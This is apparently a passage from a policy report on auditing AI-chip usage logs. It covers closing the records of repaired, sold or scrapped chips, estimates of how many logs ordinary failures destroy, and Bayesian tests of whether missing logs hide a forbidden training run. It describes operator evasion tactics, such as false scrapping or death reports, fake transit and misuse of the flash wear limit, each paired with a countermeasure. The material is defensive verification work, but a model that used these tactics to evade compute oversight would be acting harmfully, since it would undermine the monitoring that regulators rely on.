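An honest operator needs a way to challenge a result, because equipment sometimes produces errors. Nvidia's monitoring service once displayed duplicate serial numbers for some chips, which an inspector might have taken as a sign of replicas. If one reading in 200 produced a false mismatch, the example fleet would have one about every three years, but a worldwide system with 154,000 readings a year would have 770 a year.

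A fair procedure would start with a second reading on different equipment, with the inspectors and the operator both present. If the mismatch remains, the inspectors seal the chip and both sides keep a copy of the log. The operator then has a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to produce repair records or ask for an examination at a laboratory that both sides accept. The inspectors' report should include their finding and the operator's explanation.

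The operator shouldn't be able to gain time by appealing. Scheduled deletion of related records has to stop as soon as the inspectors find the mismatch, and other inspections should continue.

Refusing an inspection is different from contesting its result. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal as a procedural violation. An auditor could then act on the refusal without proving what the chips had computed, and an operator with a legitimate secret would know the consequences of keeping inspectors out.

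## Closing the record of a chip that is repaired, sold or scrapped

Inspectors can't read the log of a chip that has left the building. Suppose one chip in the forbidden run fails on day 60, 19 days after taking the snapshot in the example. The operator returns it to the manufacturer and gets a replacement. If inspectors collect logs only when they visit, the only copy of the hash leaves with the dead chip, and inspectors arriving on day 120 find a different chip in its place.

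A log can also disappear when a repairer wipes it, a buyer overwrites it or a recycler shreds the board. These events are routine in data centers, so an operator could use one to get rid of evidence without looking suspicious. To prevent this, the operator closes the record before the chip leaves. The operator takes a final reading, the archive confirms receipt, and the chip registry records where the chip went. The closing procedures below are proposals, but they build on existing warranty practice and EU rules for truck tachographs.

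### How warranty returns work now

Nvidia's support terms allow a return only after one of its support engineers has confirmed the fault. If Nvidia sends the replacement first, the customer must ship the old part within ten days of receiving the new one. That is plenty of time to read the usage record remotely, but an auditor who visits once a month would often come too late.

In its *RMA Process* (2023), Nvidia asks customers returning a data-center GPU to send a report on the whole system and the log of a hardware test called the Field Diagnostic. The system report includes output from nvidia-smi, so it probably contains the board's lifetime error counts. The report already serves as a crude final reading of the chip, but it goes to the chipmaker and comes from software on the operator's computer.

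If the chip is too damaged to run these tools, the customer describes the failure and what they did to rule out other causes, such as trying the board in another machine. At that stage, the evidence that the chip is dead is mostly the customer's own account.

Many returned chips still work well enough to be read. Nvidia's *RMA Policy* accepts a GPU for return if its memory can no longer be repaired with spare rows and the Field Diagnostic has validated the failure. A chip that can run this test can probably also sign a final reading.

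Chipmakers could enforce a final reading of a chip's usage record at little cost through their rules for returns. Nvidia already rejects returns for faults that occur only with memory-error protection switched off, and warns that missing log files may delay a return. It could also reject or delay returns that lack a final reading.

### Erasing data without erasing the log

Some manufacturers publish a statement of volatility, which lists the parts of a server that keep data without power, so that customers know what to clear before the equipment leaves the building. BCM's *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product* lists 64 MB of memory for a server board's start-up software and another 64 MB for its management controller, and marks both as containing no user data. If the controller held a second copy of the usage log, the statement would need a warning not to clear that memory until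 the archive had confirmed receipt of the log.

The disks are a bigger problem because they may hold memory copies that the auditor still needs. Nvidia's manual for its DGX H100 and H200 servers includes a procedure for permanently destroying all data on the disks, which is sensible before a return but would also destroy these copies. Over 13 months, a server with eight chips could produce up to 25 TB of them. The operator should keep the copies on separate storage from the start, or move them there and check their hashes before wiping the disks.

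Customers can also pay to keep failed parts. Nvidia's *Value Add Support Services* offers this for certain DGX servers and network equipment, because the parts may contain sensitive data. Nvidia's *Media Retention Services* (2020), a datasheet for the DGX A100, describes a comprehensive version that covers every component of the system.

This service could help an auditor. The operator would put the failed board in a sealed store, and inspectors would examine it on their next visit. Without a rule requiring this, the operator could destroy the board instead.

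### Before a repair

A repair would follow these steps:

1. The operator notifies the auditor and checks that no inspection or inquiry covers the chip.
2. It reads the log through the management controller.
3. The firmware writes a closing entry with the date, the reason and the running total, then signs the entry count and the latest link of the hash chain.
4. The archive returns a signed receipt, and the chip may leave.
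5. The repairer records which part it replaced, with the old and new serial numbers.
6. If the same chip comes back, its log continues from the closing entry.

The reading should come before any troubleshooting. Nvidia's instructions include restarting the machine and reseating the board, and a failing chip might not survive either step. At a site with no outside connection, a sealed local archive could issue the receipt.

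The closing entry also lets the auditor see what happened during the repair. If a chip left with 10,566 entries and came back with 10,590, the repairer's tests should account for the 24 new entries.

What the repair note has to contain depends on the part:

| Part replaced | Effect on the records | What to note |
|---|---|---|
| Fan or power supply | None | Date, and the numbers of any seals changed |
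| Disk | Memory copies or the host's copy of the log may be lost | Disk serial number and where the other copies are |
| Management controller | The second copy of the log is lost | Number of entries in that copy |
| Flash on the chip's board | The log is lost, if it was stored there | Final reading, and the link from which the new log continues |
| Whole board with the chip | The log and the signing key leave together | Both chips' serial numbers and the closing entry |

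The record may also need to note when the host's processor is replaced. Shavit suggests that a chip that cannot attest to its own firmware could be permanently paired with a host processor that can. Replacing that processor would then break the link between the chip and its earlier records, unless both processors signed the handover.

Repairs also conflict with some security measures. Scher and Thiergart describe enclosures that destroy a chip if they detect tampering, and cameras used to check that declared chips stay in their data centers. A repairer probably couldn't open such an enclosure without destroying the chip, so the operator would have to replace the whole unit. The cameras would record each chip returned for repair as leaving the data center, and the auditor could match that departure with a closing entry.

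Spare chips need to be on the registry before anyone installs them. Nvidia sells spares that DGX customers keep on site, and an unregistered one could run for months without anyone expecting a log from it.

### Before a sale

When an operator sells a working chip, the seller has to close its record and the buyer has to start a new one. The two should be linked so that the auditor can follow the chip's whole history, but the buyer shouldn't see how the seller used it. The hash chain allows both:

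first link of the new log = hash(last link of the old log, sale entry)

The sale entry contains the date and the buyer's registry number. After the archive confirms the closing record, the firmware deletes the seller's entries and keeps only the last link, the entry count and the lifetime total. It also switches to a new encryption key, so neither company's key can decrypt the other's records.

Both companies then sign the registry update. The chip stays listed as in transit until it signs a random number at the buyer's site.

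Transit needs a time limit. If the operator of the example fleet pretended to sell 12,900 chips and listed them as "in transit" for 30 days, the chips could do 387,000 chip-days of work in that time, a third of the forbidden run. The auditor should therefore compare the running total in each chip's closing record with the total when the chip reappears. The two will be almost the same if the chip was really in transit.

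The chipmaker already learns of some of these moves. Nvidia's support contracts can't be transferred to a buyer, and customers have to tell Nvidia when they move equipment covered by a contract. The registry can check its records against Nvidia's, but a second-hand buyer without a contract doesn't have to report a move to Nvidia. If a seller goes bankrupt, the liquidator should have to close the records before auctioning the chips.

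### Before scrapping

A false report of scrapping is more dangerous than a lost log. If an operator reports 12,900 chips as destroyed but keeps running them elsewhere, the chips disappear from the registry and the auditor can't select them in a random sample. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the chips no longer exist.

Before a working chip is destroyed, an inspector should watch it give a final reading and sign a random number, then keep it in sight until the destruction is complete. Destruction should leave a part that someone can identify later. For example, a technician could drill through the processor but leave the package, with its engraved serial number, attached to the board.

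The US standards agency NIST has published a sample certificate for erased or destroyed storage media, with fields for the serial number and the method used. A certificate for a scrapped chip could use the same fields and add the final entry count, the archive's receipt and the inspector's signature.

The operator could keep scrapped chips in a sealed cage until an inspector's quarterly visit. It replaces roughly 450 chips a year, and even if it scrapped all of them, an inspector who spent four minutes on each would finish a quarter's chips in a day.

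If the whole fleet were retired at once, checking every drilled board would take more than 800 working days at that pace, so the auditor would have to check a sample. As with unlisted chips, a random sample of 18 would very probably include a fake if 12,900 of the 100,000 boards were fakes. Inspectors would still have to recognise it, perhaps by X-raying the package to check that it once held the right processor.

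### How tachograph rules handle lost data

A truck's tachograph can fail with driving records still inside it. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the European Union's main law on these devices, allows only approved fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers to repair them, and forbids anyone to destroy or suppress the data (European Union, 2024, version consolidated on 31 December 2024).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), as adopted, requires workshops to be able to download a unit's data and return them to the haulage company. If a malfunction prevents this even after the workshop's repair, the workshop must issue a "certificate of data un-downloadability" and keep a copy for at least two years.

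The regulation's chapter on repairs doesn't expressly require a download before every replacement. In British guidance, Transport's Friend's *Responsibilities of Tachograph Operators* advises haulage companies to ask the repair centre for a download and, if they get a certificate instead, to keep it for at least 12 months.

Under *Part VI Drivers’ Hours*, a part of Britain's Transport Act, a vehicle unit's data must be downloaded within 90 days of the last download, so a unit that fails should lose at most 90 days of records. An isolated data center could similarly copy its chips' logs to a sealed store every month, so that a chip that fails would lose at most a month of records.

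The replacement may also be a different model. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants' *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023) explains that workshops must replace faulty first-version smart tachographs with second-version ones. Workshops can use the newer workshop cards to calibrate both generations of digital tachograph. Inspectors of AI chips would likewise need tools that work with older models as well as new ones, because old boards will keep coming out of storage.

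Tachograph law also covers recorders that fail while the vehicle still runs. A driver whose card is lost or defective must apply for a new one within seven days and may normally drive without it for up to 15 days. Similarly, an AI chip may still be able to compute after its log memory fails. A 15-day grace period would be harmless for a few chips, but 12,900 chips could complete 17 percent of the forbidden run in that time, so the operator should get it for only a small number of chips at once.

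### A certificate for a dead AI chip

Suppose the chip that failed on day 60 sent its records in daily batches, with an hourly heartbeat. The archive has everything up to midnight, when the log had 10,551 entries. The last heartbeat, at 14:00, gave a count of 10,566. The chip had therefore written 15 more entries: 14 hourly readings and one snapshot hash. A certificate could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
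|---|---|
| Chip | Serial number, model, firmware version and position in the rack |
| Last heartbeat | Day 60, 14:00, with 10,566 entries |
| Already in the archive | Entries up to 10,551 |
| Not recovered from the chip | Entries 10,552 to 10,566, and any written after 14:00 |
| Attempts to read it | Second machine, management controller, direct reading of the board's flash |
| Cause of failure | Short circuit in the power supply on the board |
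| Signs of tampering | None found by eye or X-ray |
| Other copies | The host's copy of the 15 entries matches the last heartbeat |
| Location of the chip | Sealed store, awaiting return to the manufacturer |
| Issuer | Name, date and signature |

The examiner can use the line on other copies to repair most of the loss. If the host kept the 15 missing entries, the examiner can check them against the hash-chain link in the last heartbeat. A match proves that the host's copy is genuine, even though the operator controlled it.

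Only the time between the last heartbeat and the failure remains uncertain. If the chip died at 14:20, no hourly reading was due, and the chance that it took a snapshot in the 20 minutes after the last heartbeat is about 0.14 percent. If the records were collected at inspection and no other copy existed, the certificate would have to list every entry since the last reading, including the hash from day 41.

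### Who could issue the certificate

The operator can't be the one to certify the loss of its own evidence. The chipmaker has the best tools for examining a dead chip, but it depends on the operator for sales and may not want to admit that its log memory is unreliable. A repair shop that the operator chooses and pays has a similar conflict of interest.

Tachograph law deals with this by separating workshops from haulage companies. A workshop that is eligible for a haulage company's card normally can't get the card it needs to calibrate tachographs. Governments must audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years, carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10 percent of workshops each year, and withdraw approval from workshops that fail in their duties.

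For AI chips, an accredited laboratory could issue the certificates. The auditor would assign the cases, and a fund that all operators pay into would cover the fees. The chipmaker would supply the tools and the reference images but wouldn't sign the result. Because the entries are hashed or encrypted, the laboratory could recover them without learning what the chip had computed.

If sending every dead chip to the laboratory proved too slow, the manufacturer could examine most of them and the laboratory could re-examine a random tenth. The laboratory would then receive at most about 45 chips a year from the example fleet. The manufacturer would have to keep each board until the draw, so that it couldn't first discard any it didn't want re-examined.

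Rival states would probably not accept each other's laboratories, so they could examine the chip together at a neutral site, after the operator has removed any disks, and both sign the certificate. If they disagree about why the chip failed, the certificate should record both opinions, and the board should stay under both sides' seals.

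## Estimating how many logs ordinary failures will destroy

A certificate can account for one dead chip, but the auditor also needs to know how many logs a fleet normally loses. If we assume that 1 percent of chips lose their logs beyond recovery each year, the example fleet will lose about 83 logs a month. Operators have published how often AI chip faults interrupt training, but apparently nobody has measured how many of those faults would destroy a log.

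### Five kinds of gap

When a record doesn't arrive, any of five things may have happened:

| Gap | Evidence for it | Are the entries lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Late upload | The chip answers a random number, and the entries arrive later with unbroken sequence numbers | No |
| Chip switched off | After the restart, the running time and entry count continue from where they stopped | No, because none were due |
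| Working chip, damaged log | The chip signs with the right key, but entries fail their checksums or the memory is unreadable | Yes, unless there is another copy |
| Dead chip, surviving log | The chip doesn't answer, but the board's flash, the management controller or the host has entries that match the last heartbeat | Few or none |
| Chip gone | The slot is empty or holds a chip with another serial number | Everything since the last upload, unless someone finds the chip |

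The quickest check is to query the server's management controller. According to DataON, a server vendor, the controller gets a GPU's serial number, temperature and power from the GPU's own firmware, even when no operating system is running. A chip that still reports its serial number has not died or been removed. If the whole machine is off, the site's electricity readings should show a drop.

Nvidia's driver also writes numbered error messages. Nvidia's *Xid Errors* includes several that help to identify a gap:

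- 54: the board has no auxiliary power connection
- 79: the driver can't reach the chip, which has "fallen off the bus"
- 93: a wear limit stopped the driver from updating the InfoROM, the board's permanent health log
- 122 to 124: a read, write or erase failed over SPI, a type of connection that small flash memories commonly use
- 125: the InfoROM's file system failed

These messages go into the host's system log, where the operator can delete or invent them, so they can support an explanation but not prove it. Code 93 usually appears because someone has set the wear limit with an Nvidia tool. An operator could set that limit to stop a log on purpose, so the firmware that writes a usage log should ignore any limit the operator can set.

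A chip that has fallen off the bus may still work. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) lists 69 GPU incidents at GWDG, a German computing center. In 24 of them a GPU had fallen off the bus, and in three the entry was "GPU lost". Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article on one of its GPU servers, explains that missing GPUs may reappear after a power cycle. The cause is often an error in a retimer, a component that refreshes the signals between the GPU and the rest of the server. The operator should therefore try a power cycle before anyone records a chip as dead.

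### How often AI chips fail

The best-known figures come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, the working memory beside the processor. Over a year, that comes to:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1 percent of chips

The paper gives the 148 interruptions as 30.1 percent of the 419 total, but they are 35 percent. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong. If the percentage were right and the count wrong, the yearly rate would be about 8 percent.

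The figure also doesn't mean that 9 percent of the chips failed permanently. One chip can cause several interruptions, and Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days because software handled the rest.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives later figures from Meta for a job on about 32,000 chips. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3 if each Llama 3 server held eight chips. The paper doesn't state how long the job lasted, but at 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, the job's 678 interruptions would take about 73 days. If it lasted that long, GPU computing faults fell from 6.1 per 100 chips a year for Llama 3 to 0.8 for the later job, while memory faults fell only from 3.0 to 2.4.

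The two categories together therefore fell from about 9 percent to about 3 percent. The later list also has 122 faults in devices on the PCIe connection, some of which were GPUs. Counting all 122 would raise the rate to 5 percent. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in computing faults to fixes for specific problems and to quickly isolating GPUs that misbehave. An isolated chip no longer interrupts training, but it stays on the registry, and the auditor still expects a log from it.

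Failure data for newer chips covers a shorter period. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 chips over 55 days and counts 13 GPU hardware failures, which is 17 per 100 chips a year. With so few failures, the true rate could be from 9 to 29. Six of the ten failures that produced an error code involved NVLink, the connection between GPUs, so this rate isn't directly comparable with Meta's two categories.

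*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 848 older A40 and A100 chips on the Delta supercomputer over 855 days. It reports 31 cases of a GPU falling off the bus, or 1.6 per 100 chips a year, and 38,905 uncontained memory errors, 99 percent of them from one GPU. An auditor who counted each error as a failed chip would expect far too many lost logs.

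| Fleet | Event counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s | GPU hardware failures | 17 |
| 16,384 H100s at Meta | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 9 |
| About 32,000 chips at Meta | The same two categories | 3 |
| 848 A40s and A100s on Delta | GPU fallen off the bus | 1.6 |
| 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center | Replacements | 0.45 |

The last row comes from the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. The rows differ mostly because the studies counted different things, so the table can't show whether newer chips are less reliable.

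Newer chips may have more memory errors than older ones. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study that found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory (96 GB, compared with 40 GB). However, newer chips can repair more of these faults themselves. According to Nvidia, a Blackwell chip that keeps having errors in one part of its memory can switch to a spare memory channel, if it has one, before the board qualifies for replacement.

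### Why most faults leave the log intact

Many faults disappear after a restart. Kim and colleagues cite two studies of failed training jobs. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and could resolve 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Many of the other failures need only a reset or a reboot, so not all of them involve dead chips. All ten of Lablup's failures with error codes had codes that call for a restart, a reset or a reboot.

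On Delta, staff reboot the machine first and replace a GPU only if that fails. The average repair took 0.3 hours, which suggests that replacements were rare. A reboot doesn't erase non-volatile memory, so it should destroy at most the entry the firmware was writing when the fault occurred. Faults in high-bandwidth memory don't damage the log either, because the log is stored in a different memory.

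A chip's log may still be readable after an operator replaces the chip. Lablup describes a GPU that had accumulated 254 memory-row repairs but never reported an error code. Eventually the host could no longer detect it, and the operator replaced it. Nothing in that account suggests damage to the board's flash, so an inspector with a programming device could probably have read a log stored there. The rising number of repairs would also have given the operator several weeks' warning to copy the log.

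Damaged logs on working chips are harder to count because nobody has to fix them. Huawei Cloud tells customers with a corrupted InfoROM that they don't need to do anything if their services are unaffected. Cui and colleagues counted 128 failed SPI reads, about 6 per 100 chips a year. They describe these as failures to communicate with the chip's power-management unit, so the count doesn't show how often flash memory failed.

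A rough estimate needs three numbers:

lost logs = replaced chips × share of them with no readable log + log failures on working chips

| Estimate | Chips replaced per year | Share with no readable log | Log failures on working chips per year | Logs lost per year | Example fleet, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.45% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 8 |
| Central | 2% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% | 83 |
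| High | 9% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 417 |

Only the 0.45 percent comes from a count of replaced chips. The 9 percent is certainly too high, because it was calculated by counting every Llama 3 interruption from a GPU or memory fault as a dead chip. The other inputs are guesses. The most important guess is the share of logs that are unreadable, which an inexpensive trial could measure. Trying to read the log memory on the 450 or so chips that the example fleet replaces each year would give that share to within about 5 percentage points.

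### The expected number in the example fleet

At 1 percent a year, the calculation is:

100,000 × 0.01 ÷ 12 ≈ 83 lost logs a month

If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, the number of logs lost each month follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the mean, or about 9. The fleet would lose between 66 and 102 logs in roughly 19 months out of 20. Any group of 12,900 chips would lose about 11 logs a month, with a standard deviation of about 3.

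The auditor can't find this number through sampling. At six inspections a month, it would take about 17 years on average to find a chip that had lost its log that month. The auditor has to get the count from heartbeats or management controllers across the whole fleet, or from the certificates for dead chips.

Uploads reduce the number of entries lost when a chip fails, but not how often chips fail. If every chip uploads its records once a day, a chip that fails loses half a day of entries on average. The fleet's 83 failures would then destroy about four snapshot hashes a month in total. Without uploads, most of the 83 chips would lose their whole log, because inspectors read so few chips.

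### Failures that come together

Computer failures are often not independent. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013) found signs of correlation in several supercomputers by grouping failures that occurred on consecutive days. This grouping doesn't prove a common cause, but operators have since identified several common causes.

Heat is one cause of chip failure. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan, a US supercomputer, where GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet failed sooner than those in the bottom cage. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) also studied how a GPU's location in Titan affected its lifetime, in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. A cooling fault would therefore be likely to make neighbouring chips fail.

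Another cause is a defect that many components share. Salpekar and colleagues report that a firmware bug made some solid-state drives read-only. Any host that kept its copy of the usage logs on one of those drives would have stopped recording. Identical flash chips that write at the same rate also wear out at about the same time, as Tesla's recall showed. A fleet bought in one order could therefore lose thousands of logs within a few months.

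Some machines also fail repeatedly. In the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, seven machines caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Failures also cluster when equipment is new. On Delta, most of the serious memory errors occurred during testing, before normal operation began.

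Power failures usually switch off many chips without destroying their logs. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, one after a tornado disturbed the power supply, and none resulted from a GPU failure. Fires are much worse because they can destroy the chips, the hosts and any archive in the same building. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data center destroyed a cloud storage system that had no off-site backup.

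Clustering leaves the long-run average unchanged but makes individual months much less predictable. If logs disappear in groups of equal size, and the groups are independent of one another, then:

spread = √(mean × group size)

For groups of eight, as when a fault ruins a whole server, the spread is √(83 × 8), or about 26. Other patterns give these results:

| How the logs disappear | Average per month | Spread |
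|---|---|---|
| One chip at a time, independently | 83 | 9 |
| Whole servers of 8 chips | 83 | 26 |
| Whole racks of 72 chips | 83 | 77 |
| One at a time, but the underlying rate varies by about a quarter from month to month | 83 | 23 |
| 75 single chips a month, plus a fire once a decade that destroys 1,000 | 83 | 92 |

Suppose the auditor assumes that failures are independent and treats any month with more than 110 lost logs as unusual. An honest operator would exceed that limit about once every 36 years if the assumption were right, but about once every six months if every failure destroyed a whole server's logs. A real fleet would be somewhere in between, since most faults affect a single chip.

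The fire distorts the spread differently, by making it far too wide for an ordinary month. In 119 months out of 120, the fleet would lose about 75 logs, with a spread of 9 rather than 92. The auditor should record the fire as a separate event and leave its 1,000 logs out of the monthly count.

For everything else, the auditor can estimate the spread from the fleet's own history. Suppose the fleet lost 60, 75, 83, 90 and 107 logs in five different months. The average is 83 and the spread is 17, almost twice what independent failures would produce. Five months of counts are too few to rely on, and two years would be much better. Until a fleet has that history, the auditor could use pooled figures from other operators with similar chips, cooling and log memory.

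## Judging whether missing logs point to concealment

In the example fleet, 1,000 chips without logs for a year could have done about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a third of the forbidden run. About 3,200 chips could have done the whole run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. An auditor who finds logs missing therefore has to estimate both how much computing could have gone unrecorded and how likely it is that the operator is hiding any.

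### How much missing time is too much

The forbidden run needs 1.16 million chip-days. If the unexplained time adds up to less than that over the longest period a run could last, the run can't have taken place on the registered chips. For lost logs, this gives a limit:

most lost logs = H ÷ (r × d)

H is the FLOP of forbidden training, r is the FLOP one chip does in a day, and d is the number of days of records that each loss destroys. If each loss destroys a year of records, the limit is about 3,200 lost logs a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP and 317 for a run of 10^25. If the chips were three times as fast, both limits would fall to a third.

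Ordinary failure, at the central estimate of 83 lost logs a month, destroys 1,000 logs a year. An honest operator would stay within the first limit but exceed the second three times over. At the high estimate of 417 a month, even the first limit would be too tight. The way out is to copy the records more often, so that each loss destroys fewer days:

| How often records leave the chip | Chip-days lost with 1,000 logs | Share of a 10^26 run | Share of a 10^25 run |
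|---|---|---|---|
| Never, with a log reaching back a year | 365,000 | 32 percent | 315 percent |
| Monthly | 15,000 | 1.3 percent | 13 percent |
| Daily | 500 | 0.04 percent | 0.4 percent |

Missing logs count toward the same limit as jobs the auditor couldn't verify. If 900,000 chip-days of declared work remain unverified, missing logs can cover only another 257,000 chip-days before the auditor can no longer rule out the run.

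The calculation also assumes that chips reported dead have stopped working. An operator who reported 50 working chips as dead each month and kept them running would accumulate enough computing time for the forbidden run in a little over three years. With chips three times as fast, it would take less than two years.

### Weighing one bad month

Suppose the fleet reports 130 lost logs in a month when the auditor expected 83. Under ordinary failure, all 130 losses are genuine. Under concealment, 80 are genuine and the operator has falsely reported 50 working chips as dead. Bayes' rule gives the odds of concealment:

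odds after = odds before × (chance of the gap under concealment ÷ chance of the gap under ordinary failure)

Since the operator chose to add exactly 50, the fraction compares the chance of 80 ordinary losses with the chance of 130. This ratio depends on how much the monthly count normally varies. The five months of sample history have a spread of 17, and a bell curve with that spread makes 80 losses about 45 times as likely as 130. If chips failed independently, the spread would be 9 and the ratio about 100,000. If every failure disabled a server of eight chips, the spread would be 26 and the ratio only 5.

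Extreme months are more common in real failures than under a bell curve, so the ratio of 45 is probably too high. The ratio also depends on how many chips' logs the operator is supposed to have hidden, and falls to 13 if the number is 20 instead of 50. An operator who had erased the logs of all 12,900 chips in the forbidden run would have left about 13,000 gaps, so a count of 130 practically rules that out.

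The odds before the gap appeared, known as the prior, matter just as much:

| Prior chance of concealment | Spread of 9 | Spread of 17 | Spread of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 percent | 4 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9 percent | 31 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 99.99 percent | 83 percent | 36 percent |

Nobody has data on how often operators conceal AI training, so the prior is a judgement. The example below uses a prior of 1 in 100 and a spread of 17, which gives a 31 percent probability of concealment. An auditor should write down the prior before seeing the month's count and report the result for several priors. Otherwise, the auditor could raise the prior because the count looks suspicious, and then use the same count again in the likelihood ratio.

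The probability that an operator is guilty depends on the prior as well as on how rare the month is. An honest fleet with a spread of 17 would lose 130 or more logs in about one month in 350, but that doesn't make the operator 99.7 percent likely to be guilty. An auditor watching 100 honest fleets of this kind would see a loss that large every three or four months.

### What other evidence adds

Some gaps in the logs disappear when a shared network connection is restored. If 48 of the 130 silent chips sit behind one failed switch, and their entries arrive complete after the repair, only 82 chips still have missing entries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank IAPS, treats chips that have stopped reporting their location as suspicious. It also warns that changes in a data center's connections can make a chip appear to have moved, and treats such a change as a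 reason to investigate further.

**Surviving parts.** A dishonest operator can't hand over a dead board for a chip that is still working elsewhere. Suppose the auditor picks ten of the 130 chips at random and a laboratory confirms that all ten are genuine and faulty. If 50 of the 130 failure reports were false, the chance of that result would be only 0.6 percent. If the operator can't produce one or more of the ten, that suggests some reports were false, but it is weaker evidence because honest operators misplace boards too. The laboratory has to check that the boards are genuine because the defendants in the US smuggling case allegedly put real serial numbers on replicas.

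A cooling fault affects neighbouring chips whatever job they are running, whereas someone concealing a job would remove logs from the chips that ran it. Suppose two jobs of equal size share a cooling system, and 40 of the 48 chips with missing logs were running the same job. If the chips had failed independently, the chance of at least 40 falling on that job would be about one in 600,000. But if they had failed as six whole servers of eight chips each, the chance of at least five servers falling on that job would be 11 percent. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the chips failed individually or together before treating their location as evidence of concealment.

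Losses that cluster between the notice of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival are suspicious, though restarting machines to prepare for the visit could also expose faults. The clearest case is a log that disappears after its chip is drawn for inspection. If a heartbeat shows that the log was intact and it is blank two hours later, the chance of an ordinary failure in that time is about one in 440,000. However, removing a board can break it, so the inspectors should watch whoever handles it.

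An operator can write its own repair notes, so the manufacturer's record of receiving the board is better evidence that a repair caused a gap in the logs. Records written before the auditor asked about the gap are also better evidence than those written afterwards.

**Power records.** A dead chip draws no current. Fifty working H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 80 kW, which is 1 percent of the power used by a site with 5,000 chips. A meter for the whole site could miss that, but a sensor on each rack should detect it. The sensors help only if the chips are still in a building that the auditor monitors.

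The electrical current a chip draws can also suggest what it was doing while its log was missing. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, but it also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so the auditor should look at how long an alarm lasts. The alarm was on for almost none of the permitted work, but for 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. A long alarm therefore shows only that the work differed from the operator's declaration. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

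The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence against hidden training than it seems. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training but still caught more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so a simple test on such training would not have exposed the problem. The experiment used only one chip and a small model.

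The next table shows how each finding would change the 31 percent if it were the only new evidence. The last three factors are guesses, while the others follow from the calculations above and the assumption that honest operators misplace 2 percent of their boards.

| New finding | Change in the odds | Chance of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 48 chips return with complete logs | Recalculated for 82 losses | 0.01 percent |
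| All ten boards are genuine and faulty | Divided by 160 | 0.3 percent |
| At least one of the ten boards is missing | Multiplied by 5.4 | 71 percent |
| Five of six failed servers come from one job | Multiplied by 9 | 80 percent |
| The manufacturer's records match the reported returns | Divided by 5 | 8 percent |
| Many losses follow the notice of inspection | Multiplied by 10 | 82 percent |
| Racks keep drawing power for chips reported dead | Multiplied by 20 | 90 percent |

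The auditor may multiply these factors only if the findings are independent. For example, one power surge could destroy five servers running the same job on the night before an inspection. Counting the location and the timing as separate evidence would then exaggerate the case against the operator.

A record kept outside the chips would reduce the need to guess why a log is missing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose such a record in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, using hashes to commit the operator to all the information that enters and leaves a data center. The hashes could survive the loss of a chip's log, but they would cover the site's traffic rather than each chip's work.

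### Testing the possible rules

A rule for missing logs has to work for both honest and dishonest operators. Suppose a fire at an honest operator's site destroys 1,000 chips and a year of records that nobody had copied. Suppose also that a dishonest operator reports 20 extra chips as dead each month and secretly keeps them running. At that pace, the forbidden run takes about five years, or about three if the chips are three times as fast.

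Ignoring missing logs protects the operator who lost them in the fire, but it would also let an operator train on any number of chips and erase their logs. The sampling formula would no longer work, because a blank log would never count against anyone.

**Counting missing time as full use** removes that incentive. The fire destroys 365,000 chip-days of logs, and ordinary failures destroy another 365,000 in a year if the logs have no copies. The total is 63 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the honest operator passes under a rule against runs of that size. Under a rule against runs of 10^25 FLOP, the same operator would exceed the limit six times over. The rule works against the dishonest operator only if a chip counts as running until an inspector has seen the dead board. The 20 chips a month then use up the operator's allowance as fast as they provide computing time. If an operator exceeds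 the limit, the auditor can no longer rule out a violation and should word the finding that way.

**Shifting the burden of proof** makes the operator explain each gap. A fire may destroy an honest operator's repair records, but the fire service's report, the insurer's file, the wreckage and the last heartbeats would still support its account. The dishonest operator needs only 20 believable explanations a month, so this rule is only as reliable as the examination of the boards.

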